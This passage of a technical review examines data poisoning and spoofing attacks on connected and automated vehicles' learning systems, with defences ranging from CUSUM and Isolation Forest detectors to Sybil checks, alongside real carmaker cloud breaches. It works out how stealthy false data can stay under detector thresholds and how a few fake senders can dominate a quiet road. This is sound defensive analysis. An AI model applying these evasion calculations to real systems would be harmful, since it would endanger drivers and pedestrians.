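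The approval authority may not see the update either. According to ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), India's rule on software updates lets manufacturers release an update without contacting the authority if it doesn't affect any approved system's compliance. They must still document it and deliver it safely and securely. If a manufacturer regards retraining as routine maintenance, its own tests may be the only ones a poisoned model has to pass. The UN's World Forum has since adopted amendments to Regulation 156, but these concern software identification numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

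ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from the standards body ISO (2024), comes closer to addressing the problem. It gives guidance on managing datasets from design to maintenance, and on measures for AI already in use. These include collecting data from the road, evaluating the risks it reveals, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model. ISO states that the specification also covers AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety, which would seem to include a model in the cloud.

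Because the technology is changing quickly, ISO guides manufacturers in building their own argument that the AI is safe, rather than trying to set detailed requirements for every system. Manufacturers should re-evaluate this argument periodically. To make a convincing argument for a model that learns from a fleet, a manufacturer would have to explain why the fleet's data can be trusted.

### Hazards that on-board sensors cannot see

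Critics object that on-board sensors can't detect hazards around corners, so refusing shared data also creates a safety risk. Suppose a car passes a parked bus at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. With half a second to react and braking of 5.9 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. An oncoming car might have detected the pedestrian in time to send a warning. Without a warning, the car would have to pass the bus at no more than 38 km/h to be able to stop in time.

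Shared data can also help protect a car against attacks on its own sensors, and a car that ignores this data loses that help. Liu and colleagues point out that roadside sensors and other vehicles can help a car notice that someone is hiding an object from it or falsifying its position.

Supporters of the local layer reply that shared data should be able to make the car more cautious but never less, a stricter version of the rule suggested earlier for reports of ice. In a barrier-function design, a reported pedestrian adds a limit on what the car may do. No message can remove a limit based on the car's own sensors, so a false report that the road is clear has no effect.

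A false report of a pedestrian would still slow the car. Engineers can reduce the risk of a rear-end collision by allowing only gentle braking until the car's own sensors confirm the danger. When braking at 2 m/s², a car needs 31 metres to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, so an early warning would still prevent the collision at the bus.

This reply succeeds only if the car is also safe when no warning comes. If designers let it pass every bus at 50 km/h because warnings usually arrive, an attacker can cause a crash by blocking a warning, and safety depends on shared data again. Passing at 38 km/h avoids that dependence but makes every journey slower. Human drivers often take the risk of passing faster, so a manufacturer that wants its cars to keep up with them will be tempted to choose the higher speed.

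### How long each kind of information can wait

Slow updates also leave cars with outdated information. A model that engineers retrain every three months may make wrong predictions about a new kind of electric scooter for weeks. The usual reply is that not all information needs to go through the same slow process. The times below are rough, but they differ enough for each kind of information to have its own checks.

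| Information | Must take effect within | Checks that fit in that time | Effect before the checks finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard warning | Seconds | Signature, physical plausibility, the car's own sensors as it gets closer | Gentle slowing that soon expires |
| Map change | Minutes to hours | Agreement among several cars, a roadside camera, the road authority | Lower speeds only |
| New model | Weeks to months | All the content checks, offline retraining, trusted scenarios, staged release | None, because the old model stays in use |

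A car that receives a hazard warning has almost no time to check it. At 110 km/h, it reaches an obstacle 500 metres ahead in 16 seconds, so it has to start slowing before anyone can confirm the report.

For a map change, the delay depends on traffic. If 5% of cars share data and the server waits for five of them to agree, the delay is three minutes on a motorway with 2,000 cars an hour and 100 minutes on a country road with 60. The server can shorten the dangerous part of the delay by lowering the mapped speed after the first report and waiting for agreement only before raising it.

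A new model can wait longest, as long as the old model and the safety layer are still safe together. The old model may not recognise an unfamiliar scooter, but the safety layer can still brake for it as a solid object. Ice is harder to handle because the layer's fixed rules are wrong on it. If the brakes can slow the car at only 1 m/s² instead of 5.9 m/s², the braking distance from 50 km/h grows from 16 metres to 96, and the car may not detect the ice until its wheels slip.

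The safety layer could apply the same one-way rule here and accept only shared reports that lower the braking strength it assumes, but it would then no longer be fully independent of shared data. An attacker who falsely reports ice could make every car on a dry road allow six times the braking distance it needs, which would bring a busy road close to a standstill.

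## Can false data that resembles normal driving be detected?

Even a safety layer that accepts only warnings from the cloud needs a way to recognise false ones. Content checks work only if harmful data looks abnormal, as it did in the traffic-signal experiment described earlier. If harmful data can pass for ordinary driving, safety has to depend on keeping attackers out, on learning methods that limit the damage, or on the car's own sensors.

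The earlier example of gentle braking suggests that it can. There, a model that predicted drivers would slow at 1 m/s² delayed an alarm by 1.6 seconds, yet braking at that rate is normal. If a fifth of real drivers brake this gently at one spot, and an attacker imitates them until there are as many false reports as honest ones, gentle braking makes up 60% of the data. No check of a single report can expose the imitations, because each one describes something that real drivers do and only the proportion of gentle braking is wrong.

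An operator with a trusted roadside camera could notice the change. After recording 200 cars, the operator would estimate the true share of gentle braking at 20%, give or take about 6 percentage points. A share of 60% in the uploaded data would stand out, but 25% would be within the margin of error. An attacker could raise the share to 25% with only about seven false reports for every 100 honest ones.

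### How small errors add up

Most detectors examine individual reports instead of proportions. A common kind predicts each new value and calculates the error r, which is the difference between the reported value and the prediction. The definition of stealth that ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, use combines the errors from several sensors into one number,

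g = rᵀS⁻¹r,

where S describes how much honest errors vary and how they are related. With a single sensor, g is the squared error divided by its usual variance. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold η, which engineers often set so that 1% of honest readings exceed it. False data is stealthy against this detector if g ≤ η throughout the attack. In practice, an attacker can also exceed η about as often as honest data does without attracting attention.

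A car-following example shows how much false data can hide when it resembles normal driving. Two cars drive at 25 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the rear car's cruise control maintains the gap. An attacker can alter the gap reading but not the speeds. Once a second, the detector predicts the gap by adding the change calculated from the two speeds to the last reported gap, then compares the prediction with the new reading. Unaltered readings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 metres, and the detector flags any difference above 0.3 metres.

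Suppose the attacker makes each reading 0.1 metres longer than predicted. The cruise control closes up slightly in response, so the reported gap stays at 20 metres while the real one shrinks by 0.1 metres every second. After 80 seconds the real gap is 12 metres, the minimum in the earlier example, and the detector has flagged nothing. An attacker who stays just under the threshold would reach that gap in about 27 seconds.

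The error grows because a gap is a running total of speed differences, and nothing brings an error in that total back towards zero. More generally, ud din and colleagues prove that in linear systems, a small constant error per reading can build up without limit in a quantity of this kind, but levels off in a quantity that tends to return to its normal value.

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, looks for errors that keep pointing the same way. It updates a total C with each reading:

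Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k).

The allowance k stops small random errors from building up, and the test raises an alarm when C reaches a limit h. With k at 0.05 metres and h at 1 metre, the attack above adds 0.05 metres to C every second. The alarm comes after 20 seconds, when the real gap is still 18 metres.

If errors in genuine readings are independent and normally distributed, this test also produces about one false alarm in 40 hours of driving, compared with one every six minutes for the 0.3-metre check. A second copy of the test can check for readings that are too short.

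An attacker who knows the settings can still get past CUSUM, but more slowly. The largest error that can remain hidden after T readings is just under kT + h, or 0.05T + 1 metres here, compared with 0.3T for the simple check. Building up an 8-metre error undetected therefore takes about 140 seconds instead of 27. A smaller allowance k would slow the attacker further, but non-malicious faults would then set off the alarm. A radar with a constant error of 0.1 metres per second in the speed difference produces exactly the same readings as the attack.

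Not every test called CUSUM would catch this drift. *Data-Driven Intrusion Detection in Vehicles* (Bian, Farsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector designed for attacks that cut off a sensor's signal. It adds up only the most recent errors and raises an alarm only if their total and their spread are both large. The errors from a steady drift have almost no spread, so this detector would probably miss it.

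CUSUM also cannot detect a trajectory that the attacker has invented entirely, because the gap and the speeds can then agree perfectly, leaving no error to add up. For poisoning, invented trajectories matter more than drift. A model that learned to expect an extra 0.1 metres per second would forecast a gap 0.4 metres too wide four seconds ahead, which delays the alarm in the earlier example by only 0.08 seconds. The invented gentle braking causes a delay 20 times as long.

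### Attacks built from recordings of normal driving

Earlier research on stealthy attacks usually assumed that the attacker knew how the vehicle and the detector worked, but the attacker in ud din and colleagues' study knows neither. It has long recordings of normal signals from the vehicle's internal network, and during the attack it can read that network and replace one sensor's messages. A generative model trained on the recordings learns to produce similar data, which the attacker uses to create false readings that look normal but mislead the controller.

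One simulation used false readings of a small electric car's sideways position as it changed lanes at 20 km/h. The car drifted up to 2.51 metres off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane. A detector of the kind defined above flagged 0.7% of readings during the attack, compared with 0.9% in normal driving.

The researchers also tried five published detectors based on neural networks, each set to flag 1% of honest readings:

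| Detector | Signals it monitors | Trained on this attack? | False readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANet | The altered one | No | 0.1% |
| INDRA | The altered one | No | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | Several | No | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | Several | Yes | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | Several | Yes | 27.9% |

The same detectors caught 70% to 100% of false readings in familiar kinds of attack, with one exception. The generative attack clearly defeated the two detectors that monitor a single signal. The evidence that it defeated the other three is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they count individual readings rather than whole attacks. If a detector that normally flags one reading in 100 suddenly flags 25, the increase is a fairly obvious warning to anyone counting the flags. However, these three detected the attack through its effect on the car's other signals, so the warning may come only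 after the car is already off course.

Another test connected a simulated lorry on cruise control to real vehicle-network hardware. The attack made the lorry travel up to 7.7 km/h too fast, while the detector flagged only 0.43% of readings. The theory also covers CUSUM tests that add up the size of the errors, but ud din and colleagues did not report trying one. A test that keeps the sign of each error, as in the car-following example, might detect errors that are mostly in one direction.

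These experiments test direct attacks on a vehicle, not attacks on a model that learns from uploads. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, which someone who only sends data to the cloud doesn't have. But an attacker who uploads from a car they control has that access and can record as much normal driving as the method needs.

### Smooth predictions that break the rules

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a manufacturer could recognise a misled model by its output, for example by rejecting any predicted path that a car could not physically follow. The researchers ran three path-predicting models live on a test car at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, without letting the models control the car. The attacker had full access to each model and slightly altered the 97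 numbers that described the scene.

Without an attack, the predicted final position was less than 0.1 metres from the true one. The stronger of two attacks raised that error to between 5.2 and 8 metres. Many of the resulting paths were still smooth enough for a car to drive, but they left the lane or overshot the exit of a turn. A check on acceleration and steering would therefore accept some of these paths, but a comparison with the map might catch them.

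The finding is about the models' predictions, and Mohan and colleagues did not test whether a detector would have noticed the altered input. It might have been easy to notice, because the attack changed every number, including markers that should be exactly 0 or 1. A simple format check could have revealed some of these changes.

### Secured roadside data as a reference

In the car-following example, the hidden error has no fixed limit because the attacker can alter every gap measurement the detector receives. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, tests the effect of adding a measurement the attacker can't alter when the attacker spoofs satellite positioning.

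When a car passes a roadside unit, an encrypted message lets it calculate its position without satellites. Until it reaches the next unit, the car updates this estimate using its own motion sensors. Software compares each satellite reading with the estimate and passes the difference, the uncertainty and a conventional error score to an Isolation Forest. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each reading from the rest. Unusual readings need fewer splits. The training data contained no attacks.

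Wang tested the method on 53 simulated trips through Seattle and on routes that 15 real vehicles recorded. In both cases, however, the sensor readings and the spoofing were simulated. The stealthy attack began with a tiny false offset that grew exponentially.

| Detector | Caught, simulated trips | Average delay | Caught, recorded routes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of single readings | 49% | 3 s | 38% | 6 s |
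| CUSUM | 22% | 14 s | 15% | 16 s |
| Isolation Forest with roadside data | 84% | 2 s | 67% | 6 s |

CUSUM came last in Wang's test, though it worked well in the car-following example, where the attacker could not alter the speeds used for each prediction. In Wang's test, the conventional detectors compared satellite readings with a position estimate that already included earlier false readings, so the differences stayed small. CUSUM also gave weight to the long period before the offset became noticeable. The quality of the estimate used for comparison therefore mattered more than the choice of detector.

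Roadside data also helped the car recover by letting it replace its corrupted estimate with a trusted position. The average position error on the simulated trips was 0.42 metres, compared with 4.6 to 5.7 metres for the other two methods.

The advantage depends on having enough roadside units. When the distance between them increased from 1,500 to 2,000 metres, the share of false readings caught in simulation fell from 84% to 65%. About a quarter of the alarms on simulated trips were false, even though every trip included an attack. In a fleet where attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would therefore be false.

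Another experiment in the thesis more closely resembles poisoning. Software estimated the length of a queue at a traffic light from the travel times that some vehicles reported, and the attacker altered a few of those times. Wired sensors in the road provided an independent estimate. An Isolation Forest that compared the two identified 60% of the attacked signal cycles, but 42% of its alarms were false. It identified only 21% of the vehicles with altered data. Replacing the suspect estimates reduced the average error in queue length from 18% to 14%.

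The roadside reference helped less here because the wired sensors' estimate was inaccurate, and the attack was often no larger than the ordinary difference between the two. In a separate comparison, however, the reference limited the error better than three robust fitting methods at every attack strength. Those methods work by finding outliers within the reported data, and subtle changes produce few outliers.

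### Limits on rational driving

*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a car's reported situation makes sense for a driver following another car. It protects adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to maintain its distance from the car ahead. A standard car-following formula gives the acceleration for any combination of gap, speed and speed difference. TRACER calculates how strongly that acceleration would respond to a small change in each of the three, and checks whether each result is within the range found in attack-free driving. If any result is out of range, a separate controller takes over and returns the car to a normal gap and speed.

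In simulations on a ring road, Yang and colleagues tried six kinds of attack ten times each, and TRACER responded in all 60 cases. For five kinds, it responded in less than a tenth of a second. Several of these were crude, such as adding large random errors to the gap or making the car follow a more distant vehicle. After the controller took over, the average error in the gap was 0.2 to 0.4 metres, depending on the kind of attack.

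The exception is the attack most relevant to stealthy data. It froze the car's speed reading at its value when the attack began. In steady traffic that value stays nearly correct for a while, and TRACER took 8.7 seconds on average to respond. A car at motorway speed travels more than 200 metres in that time.

The perfect score is little evidence that an attacker who knows the permitted ranges and stays inside them would be caught. Yang and colleagues leave unfamiliar attacks to future work, and they report no false-alarm rate. They also set the ranges using steady simulated traffic. Real traffic stops and starts, which would probably widen the ranges and let larger falsifications pass undetected.

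### Reducing the effect without detecting the cause

Randomised smoothing can limit the harm from some false data without detecting it. It makes several copies of a vehicle's recorded movements, adds small random changes to each, runs the forecasting model on every copy, and averages the forecasts. This reduces the effect of false inputs that work only because of their exact values.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested randomized smoothing with 20 copies on two forecasting models. The attacker knew each model fully and could shift a vehicle's recorded path slightly, as long as the path stayed physically possible. The two datasets came from a driving simulator and German roundabouts.

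Smoothing helped most with a model called Trajectron++ on the roundabout data. Shifting the path by at most 0.25 metres raised the model's average forecasting error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing the positions cut this to 1.41 metres, and a version that also used smoothing during training cut it to 0.49. Without an attack, both versions roughly tripled the error, to between 0.34 and 0.38 metres. On the simulator data, the best setting only reduced the same model's error under this attack from 0.66 to 0.64 metres. On the roundabout data, a badly chosen setting roughly doubled the error under attack, to 10.6 metres.

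Schumann and colleagues do not state whether the attacker took the smoothing into account. Doing so could make the attack more effective. The defence also assumes that the model is sound and only its input is false. If poisoning has taught a model that drivers brake gently at one spot, all 20 copies will produce much the same wrong forecast, and averaging the forecasts will change little.

### Comparing like with like

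Wang's detector caught 84% of false readings and ud din and colleagues' best one caught 28%, but these figures don't show which detector is better. The attacks, the signals and the false-alarm rates were all different. The conditions of each test are more informative:

| Defence | Had it learned from the attack? | Did the attacker know the defence? | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network detectors (ud din and colleagues) | Two of five had | No | Simulated car |
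| Isolation Forest with roadside data (Wang) | No | No, only the usual position checks | Simulated trips and recorded routes |
| TRACER (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | Simulated ring road |
| Randomised smoothing (Schumann and colleagues) | No | It knew the model, perhaps not the smoothing | Driving simulator and recorded roundabouts |

Training on an attack seems to matter less than access to independent signals. The two detectors trained on the generative attack did about as well as the one that monitored several signals without such training, and far better than the two that monitored only the altered signal. Wang's detector was not trained on attacks either, but it had a trusted position to compare against.

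Both successful detectors faced attackers who were not trying to evade them. The generative attacker didn't know the detectors either, yet it evaded two of them almost completely, so those two failed under conditions no harder for the defender than the ones in which the others succeeded. Detection would probably be worse on the road than in simulation, as Wang's lower scores on recorded routes suggest.

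### A test that would settle it

None of these experiments measures how much harm an attacker can do while remaining undetected by a known detector. A decisive test would have four steps:

1. Researchers collect uploaded trajectories from real traffic at many sites, with roadside cameras recording what each car actually did.
2. The defenders publish their detector, including its thresholds, and show that it rejects no more than 0.1% of honest trajectories.
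3. A separate team designs false trajectories that the detector rejects no more often than honest ones. The team adds them to the data of an online learner until they make up 1%, 5% and then 20% of all reports.
4. The researchers count the additional violations that the safety-violation detector misses, and measure how late its other alarms are, at sites that neither team used for its designs.

Content checks could provide most of the defence if 20% false data delayed alarms by only a tenth of a second and caused the detector to miss no additional violations, but not if 5% delayed alarms by a second or more. The researchers should then repeat the test without giving the detector camera data, because most roads have no trusted camera to compare with.

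## How many data sources can one attacker control?

The test outlined above sets the attacker's share of the reports at 1%, 5% and 20%, but nobody knows what share a real attacker could reach. Robust aggregation and cross-checking both assume that most of the relevant data is honest, and neither can ensure that it is.

Supporters of sender authentication want it to limit how many data sources one attacker can control by requiring a real vehicle for each additional sender. They can therefore argue that the other two defences depend on authentication. Critics reply that one break-in at a manufacturer might give an attacker thousands of authenticated senders. The local safety layer doesn't need honest reports, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

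### A tiny share of the fleet can be most of a road

Suppose 20 of the 100,000 senders in a fleet are false, or 0.02%, which any robust method could handle. If all 20 report from one country road in an hour when only five honest vehicles use it, they supply 80% of that road's reports. For the averaging learner described earlier, the limit on the expected shift then rises from 0.0002 radii to 4 radii. In the motorway example, 4 radii is two seconds, the entire original gap.

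The share depends on which reports the server combines. Except for the first row, the numbers of honest vehicles here are only illustrative, and each sender counts once:

| Reports that the server combines | Honest vehicles | False share with 20 false senders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| One town for a day | 1,980 | 1% |
| One stretch of motorway for an hour | 100 | 17% |
| One country road for a day | 35 | 36% |
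| The same road for an hour | 5 | 80% |

A server can dilute false reports by combining data from more roads or longer periods, but it then takes longer to notice roadworks or ice at one spot. The attacker also chooses which road to target. If the server doesn't verify positions, the same 20 senders can dominate a different quiet road every hour without any vehicle going there.

In federated learning, a false majority can also arise by chance, because the server often uses only some of the vehicles in each round. If a tenth of a large fleet is malicious and the server picks ten vehicles at random, at least half of them will be malicious in about one in 600 rounds. Picking 100 vehicles makes this chance negligible.

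### A thousand fake cars on one server

The clearest evidence on the computing resources needed to fake senders is about ten years old and comes from Waze, a Google-owned phone navigation app that estimates traffic speeds from the positions users' phones report. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes software that imitated these phones. It ran 1,000 virtual vehicles on a single server, using 11% of the server's memory and 2% of its processing power.

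The researchers made these virtual vehicles drive at 15 mph along a rural Texas highway at night, after checking that no real users were within miles. A traffic jam appeared on Waze within five minutes and stayed for the whole hour of the test. On 18 other empty roads in the United States and Canada, a single slow virtual car was always enough to make Waze show a jam.

On a busier road, the false cars have to outweigh the honest ones. By mixing slow and fast virtual cars, Wang and colleagues worked out how Waze combined their speeds:

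estimated speed = (S₁N₁ + S̄N₂) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ is the number of cars in the larger group, S₁ is that group's speed, N₂ is the number in the smaller group, and S̄ is the average speed of all the cars. If 20 honest cars drive at 65 mph and five false ones report 10 mph, a plain average gives 54 mph, while this formula gives about 63. With 20 false cars and five honest ones, the plain average is 21 mph and the formula gives about 12. Giving the majority extra weight therefore protects against a few false senders but makes a false majority more powerful.

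The experiment misled a live service but did not poison a model. Waze removed the fake jam within two to five minutes after the reported speeds returned to normal. Fake accounts were also very cheap. A script could register 1,000 in a day, whereas a vehicle with a factory-installed key costs thousands of dollars. But some false data spread beyond Waze, because Google Maps displayed its fake accidents, though not its fake jams, without verifying them.

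Researchers still treat the question of how many data sources one attacker can control as an open problem. In *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, Eryonucu and Papadimitratos call Sybil attacks a significant threat to services that collect data from phones, such as Google Maps.

### Checking that a sender is really there

Wang and colleagues' own defence relies on the short range of a phone's Wi-Fi. The server instructs one phone to broadcast a random code and another, supposedly nearby, to report the code it receives. Software imitating a phone from a distant computer cannot receive the broadcast. In cars moving at about 65 mph, the check succeeded 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

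Over months, these confirmed meetings form a network. An honest driver's phone gains links to many others, while fake phones can link only to one another and to the few real phones the attacker owns. An algorithm can find the fake group because it has few links to everyone else. Adding more fake phones doesn't help the attacker, because only real phones can link to honest drivers' phones.

This works least well on quiet roads, where an attacker needs the fewest false senders. A driver who rarely meets another participant has few links and may look like a fake. Roadside units could act as witnesses, but they are scarce in the countryside too. *Detecting Sybil Attacks using Proofs of Work and Location in VANETs* (2019) notes that one attacker can create valid trajectories that seem to come from different vehicles where roadside units are sparse. It proposes combining proof of location with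 proof of work, so that each extra identity takes real computing effort to create. Software then links suspicious trajectories and looks for the largest group in which every pair is linked.

*Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) surveys other checks and describes their weaknesses. An attacker with several radios can defeat a comparison of signal strengths, and Sybil identities can outvote honest vehicles when neighbours vote on which vehicles are genuine.

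More recent work tries to keep fake accounts out from the start. *ARGUS*, a research poster by Eryonucu, screens new accounts using records of a phone's battery, presumably because software posing as a phone would have to fake the way a real battery drains and charges. For cars, a factory-installed key already does much of this screening.

A compromised car that is on the road passes every presence test. The tests are still useful, because an attacker who wants 20 votes on a country road must bring 20 vehicles or take over 20 that are already there.

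### Flaws that reached whole fleets

Breaking into a manufacturer's systems could be cheaper than acquiring vehicles. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found several flaws in carmakers' web and cloud services that exposed very large numbers of cars.

*Now-Patched Kia Vulnerabilities Could Have Allowed Remote Control* (Yang and Cheng, 2024) describes flaws that revealed owners' personal details and let an outsider who knew only a Kia's licence plate unlock or start the car within half a minute. *Hacking Subaru* (Curry) reports that in November 2024 two researchers gained access to an internal Subaru website covering every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop, lock and unlock a car and see a year of its location history, accurate to within 5 metres. When they unlocked a friend's car with her permission, she received no notification. Subaru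 fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

News of a leak at the Volkswagen group broke the following month. Hale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, reports that data from about 800,000 electric cars, including their precise positions, had been openly accessible for several months. A 2025 conference talk, summarised in InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, described a flaw in a carmaker's dealer platform that let an outsider create an administrator account for the whole country, look up owners, reassign cars and control them remotely.

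The latest case is from November 2026. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes reading customers' details and changing who had access to their accounts at an unnamed carmaker. The post also describes a way to send remote commands. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers*, which appears to cover the same research, reports that the flaws affected two carmakers and have since been patched at both.

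| Service | Reading data | Sending commands | Altering data used for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia, 2024 | Owners' details | Yes | Not reported |
| Subaru, 2024 | Owners' details, a year of locations | Yes | Not reported |
| Volkswagen group, 2024 | Owners' details, precise locations | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dealer platform, 2025 | Owners' details | Yes | Not reported |
| Unnamed carmaker, 2026 | Account details | Yes | Not reported |

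The researchers were mostly investigating privacy and theft, so the last column doesn't prove that the learning data was safe. Remote commands go from the company to the car, while training data goes the other way, often through a different service. The Volkswagen leak came closest to the learning data because the flaw was in the cloud service that received uploads from cars on the road, but Hale describes only data that outsiders could read.

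An attacker who can only read data can still use precise location records to find roads with few participating cars at night, where a handful of false senders would form a majority. These records may not show how people drive, however. Subaru's records, for instance, listed where drivers had started their engines or used a remote command, which is too little information to imitate a trajectory.

Curry warns more generally that carmakers give employees very broad access and rely on trust. If a company's training database is equally open to its staff, one stolen employee account might let an attacker add reports under the names of many cars. Other companies may hold such accounts too. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists fleet managers, car-rental firms, insurers and parking operators among the outside organisations whose systems exchange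 data with vehicles.

An attacker could also take over many genuine cars that share a flaw. In 2015, researchers remotely interfered with the driving functions of a Jeep Cherokee, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the fault (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Each hijacked car would have its own valid key, so the server would count it as an independent sender. The number of certificates is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent sources.

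### What a count of 413 flaws can show

Break-ins that make the news are a poor guide to where weaknesses usually are. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology counted weaknesses more systematically in a study published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. As Öz describes, they collected automotive flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database and checked them against other sources. They then classified the 413 flaws by affected software, severity, and the stage of development at which each arose.

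External applications (including phone apps, websites and cloud services) had the largest share of the flaws at 36.2%, or about 150. Chip systems and embedded software had 23.5%, and telematics, the software that records and transmits data about the car, had 14.8%. According to Hale, the share in external applications had nearly tripled since the previous decade. Basu was surprised at how basic some of the weaknesses were, such as passwords unchanged since installation.

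The team separately scanned 20 open-source projects connected with automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that developers reuse. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that neither figure is a count of hacked cars. An attacker may need special conditions or physical access to use a flaw, and finding a vulnerable library in a project doesn't show that any car runs it in an exploitable form. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

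The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on who looks for them and what they publish. Mitchell (2026), in *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2*, reports that PCA Cyber Security analysed 345 automotive vulnerabilities for one quarter of 2026, nearly as many as the Swedish team found in 33 months. The difference could reflect more flaws, more searching or a broader definition. A carmaker may also fix a flaw in its own website without anyone adding it to a public database, so the count could understate the weaknesses in cloud services.

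The study shows that flaws are often found in the systems around a car, but it does not show how many of the about 150 flaws would let an outsider submit driving data for a poisoning attack.

### No documented case of poisoned vehicle learning

There appears to be no public record of a real attack that changed what a vehicle's model had learned.

This absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Safety-violation detectors that learn continually from other people's cars are still research projects, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary error in a map or a forecast, and a manufacturer that discovered an attack might not disclose it.

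### When most of the reports are false

Once an attacker has a local majority, the defences can help the attacker. Suppose five honest drivers take an exit at 60 km/h and 20 false senders report 90. The median is 90, and a filter that rejects outliers discards the five drivers' reports. If the server also lowers its trust in senders that disagree with the majority, it may block the five drivers' cars and make the next attack easier.

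Four false senders against the five honest ones leave the median at an honest value, but six make it a false one. An operator that sees the system withstand a small attack therefore can't assume that a slightly larger one would do only slightly more harm.

A system that learns about individual roads has to accept that some exits differ from others, so it can't treat 90 km/h at the exit as suspicious just because that speed is unusual in the fleet's data from other exits.

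### Ways to avoid relying on a local majority

One option is for the server to learn nothing about a place until enough different vehicles have reported from it. To be sure that 20 false senders are in the minority, the server needs at least 41 senders, 21 of them honest. At five new honest cars an hour, that takes a little over four hours. On a lane that only three families use, the server may never hear from enough vehicles and would have to keep using its general model for similar roads. The rule also requires a realistic estimate of how many senders one attacker can control.

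Operators can limit how many data sources one attacker controls by counting each physical car once a day, however many certificates or accounts it uses. They can also have the training system check each car's signature instead of trusting the upload service. An attacker who broke into the upload service could then read or delete reports, but couldn't forge them for cars whose keys they didn't have.

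*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes using roadside units and the cloud to look for Sybil attacks, because the signs are spread over too many vehicles for any single car to see. However, the cloud part of the design uses Krum and the median to combine model updates, so it still needs an honest majority. The proposal includes no experiments.

Other designs, such as the trust-based controller that Ahmad and colleagues tested, don't rely on a majority. But that controller assumes that an attacker can invent only a limited number of cars. With more fake cars, real drivers would have more vehicles to keep clear of and would be delayed longer. Testing each update on trusted data, as described earlier, also doesn't rely on a majority.

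Basu recommends strictly separating the systems that control a car from its entertainment and other connected systems. This would limit what an intruder could make the car do directly. It gives less protection against poisoning, because a new model has to cross that boundary before the car can use it.

### Measurements that only operators can make

Measurement could largely settle how much a fleet depends on authentication. The most useful measurement is the number of different vehicles that report from each stretch of road in each hour, and manufacturers already have the data for it. Even for Mobileye's 8 million cars, the important figure is how much of the road network has fewer than, say, 40 of them reporting during the period over which the system learns.

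The second measurement is the price of a false sender. A manufacturer could estimate it by hiring a team to obtain as many accepted identities as possible within a fixed budget, using bought cars, salvaged parts and stolen accounts. Few roads are at risk if $100,000 buys three senders, but even a busy motorway is at risk if it buys 3,000.

Security tests should also cover the upload service and the training database, using harmless marked reports that engineers can trace and remove. Testers would record whether one flaw let them submit data under many cars' names, how many reports reached a model, and how long it took anyone to notice.
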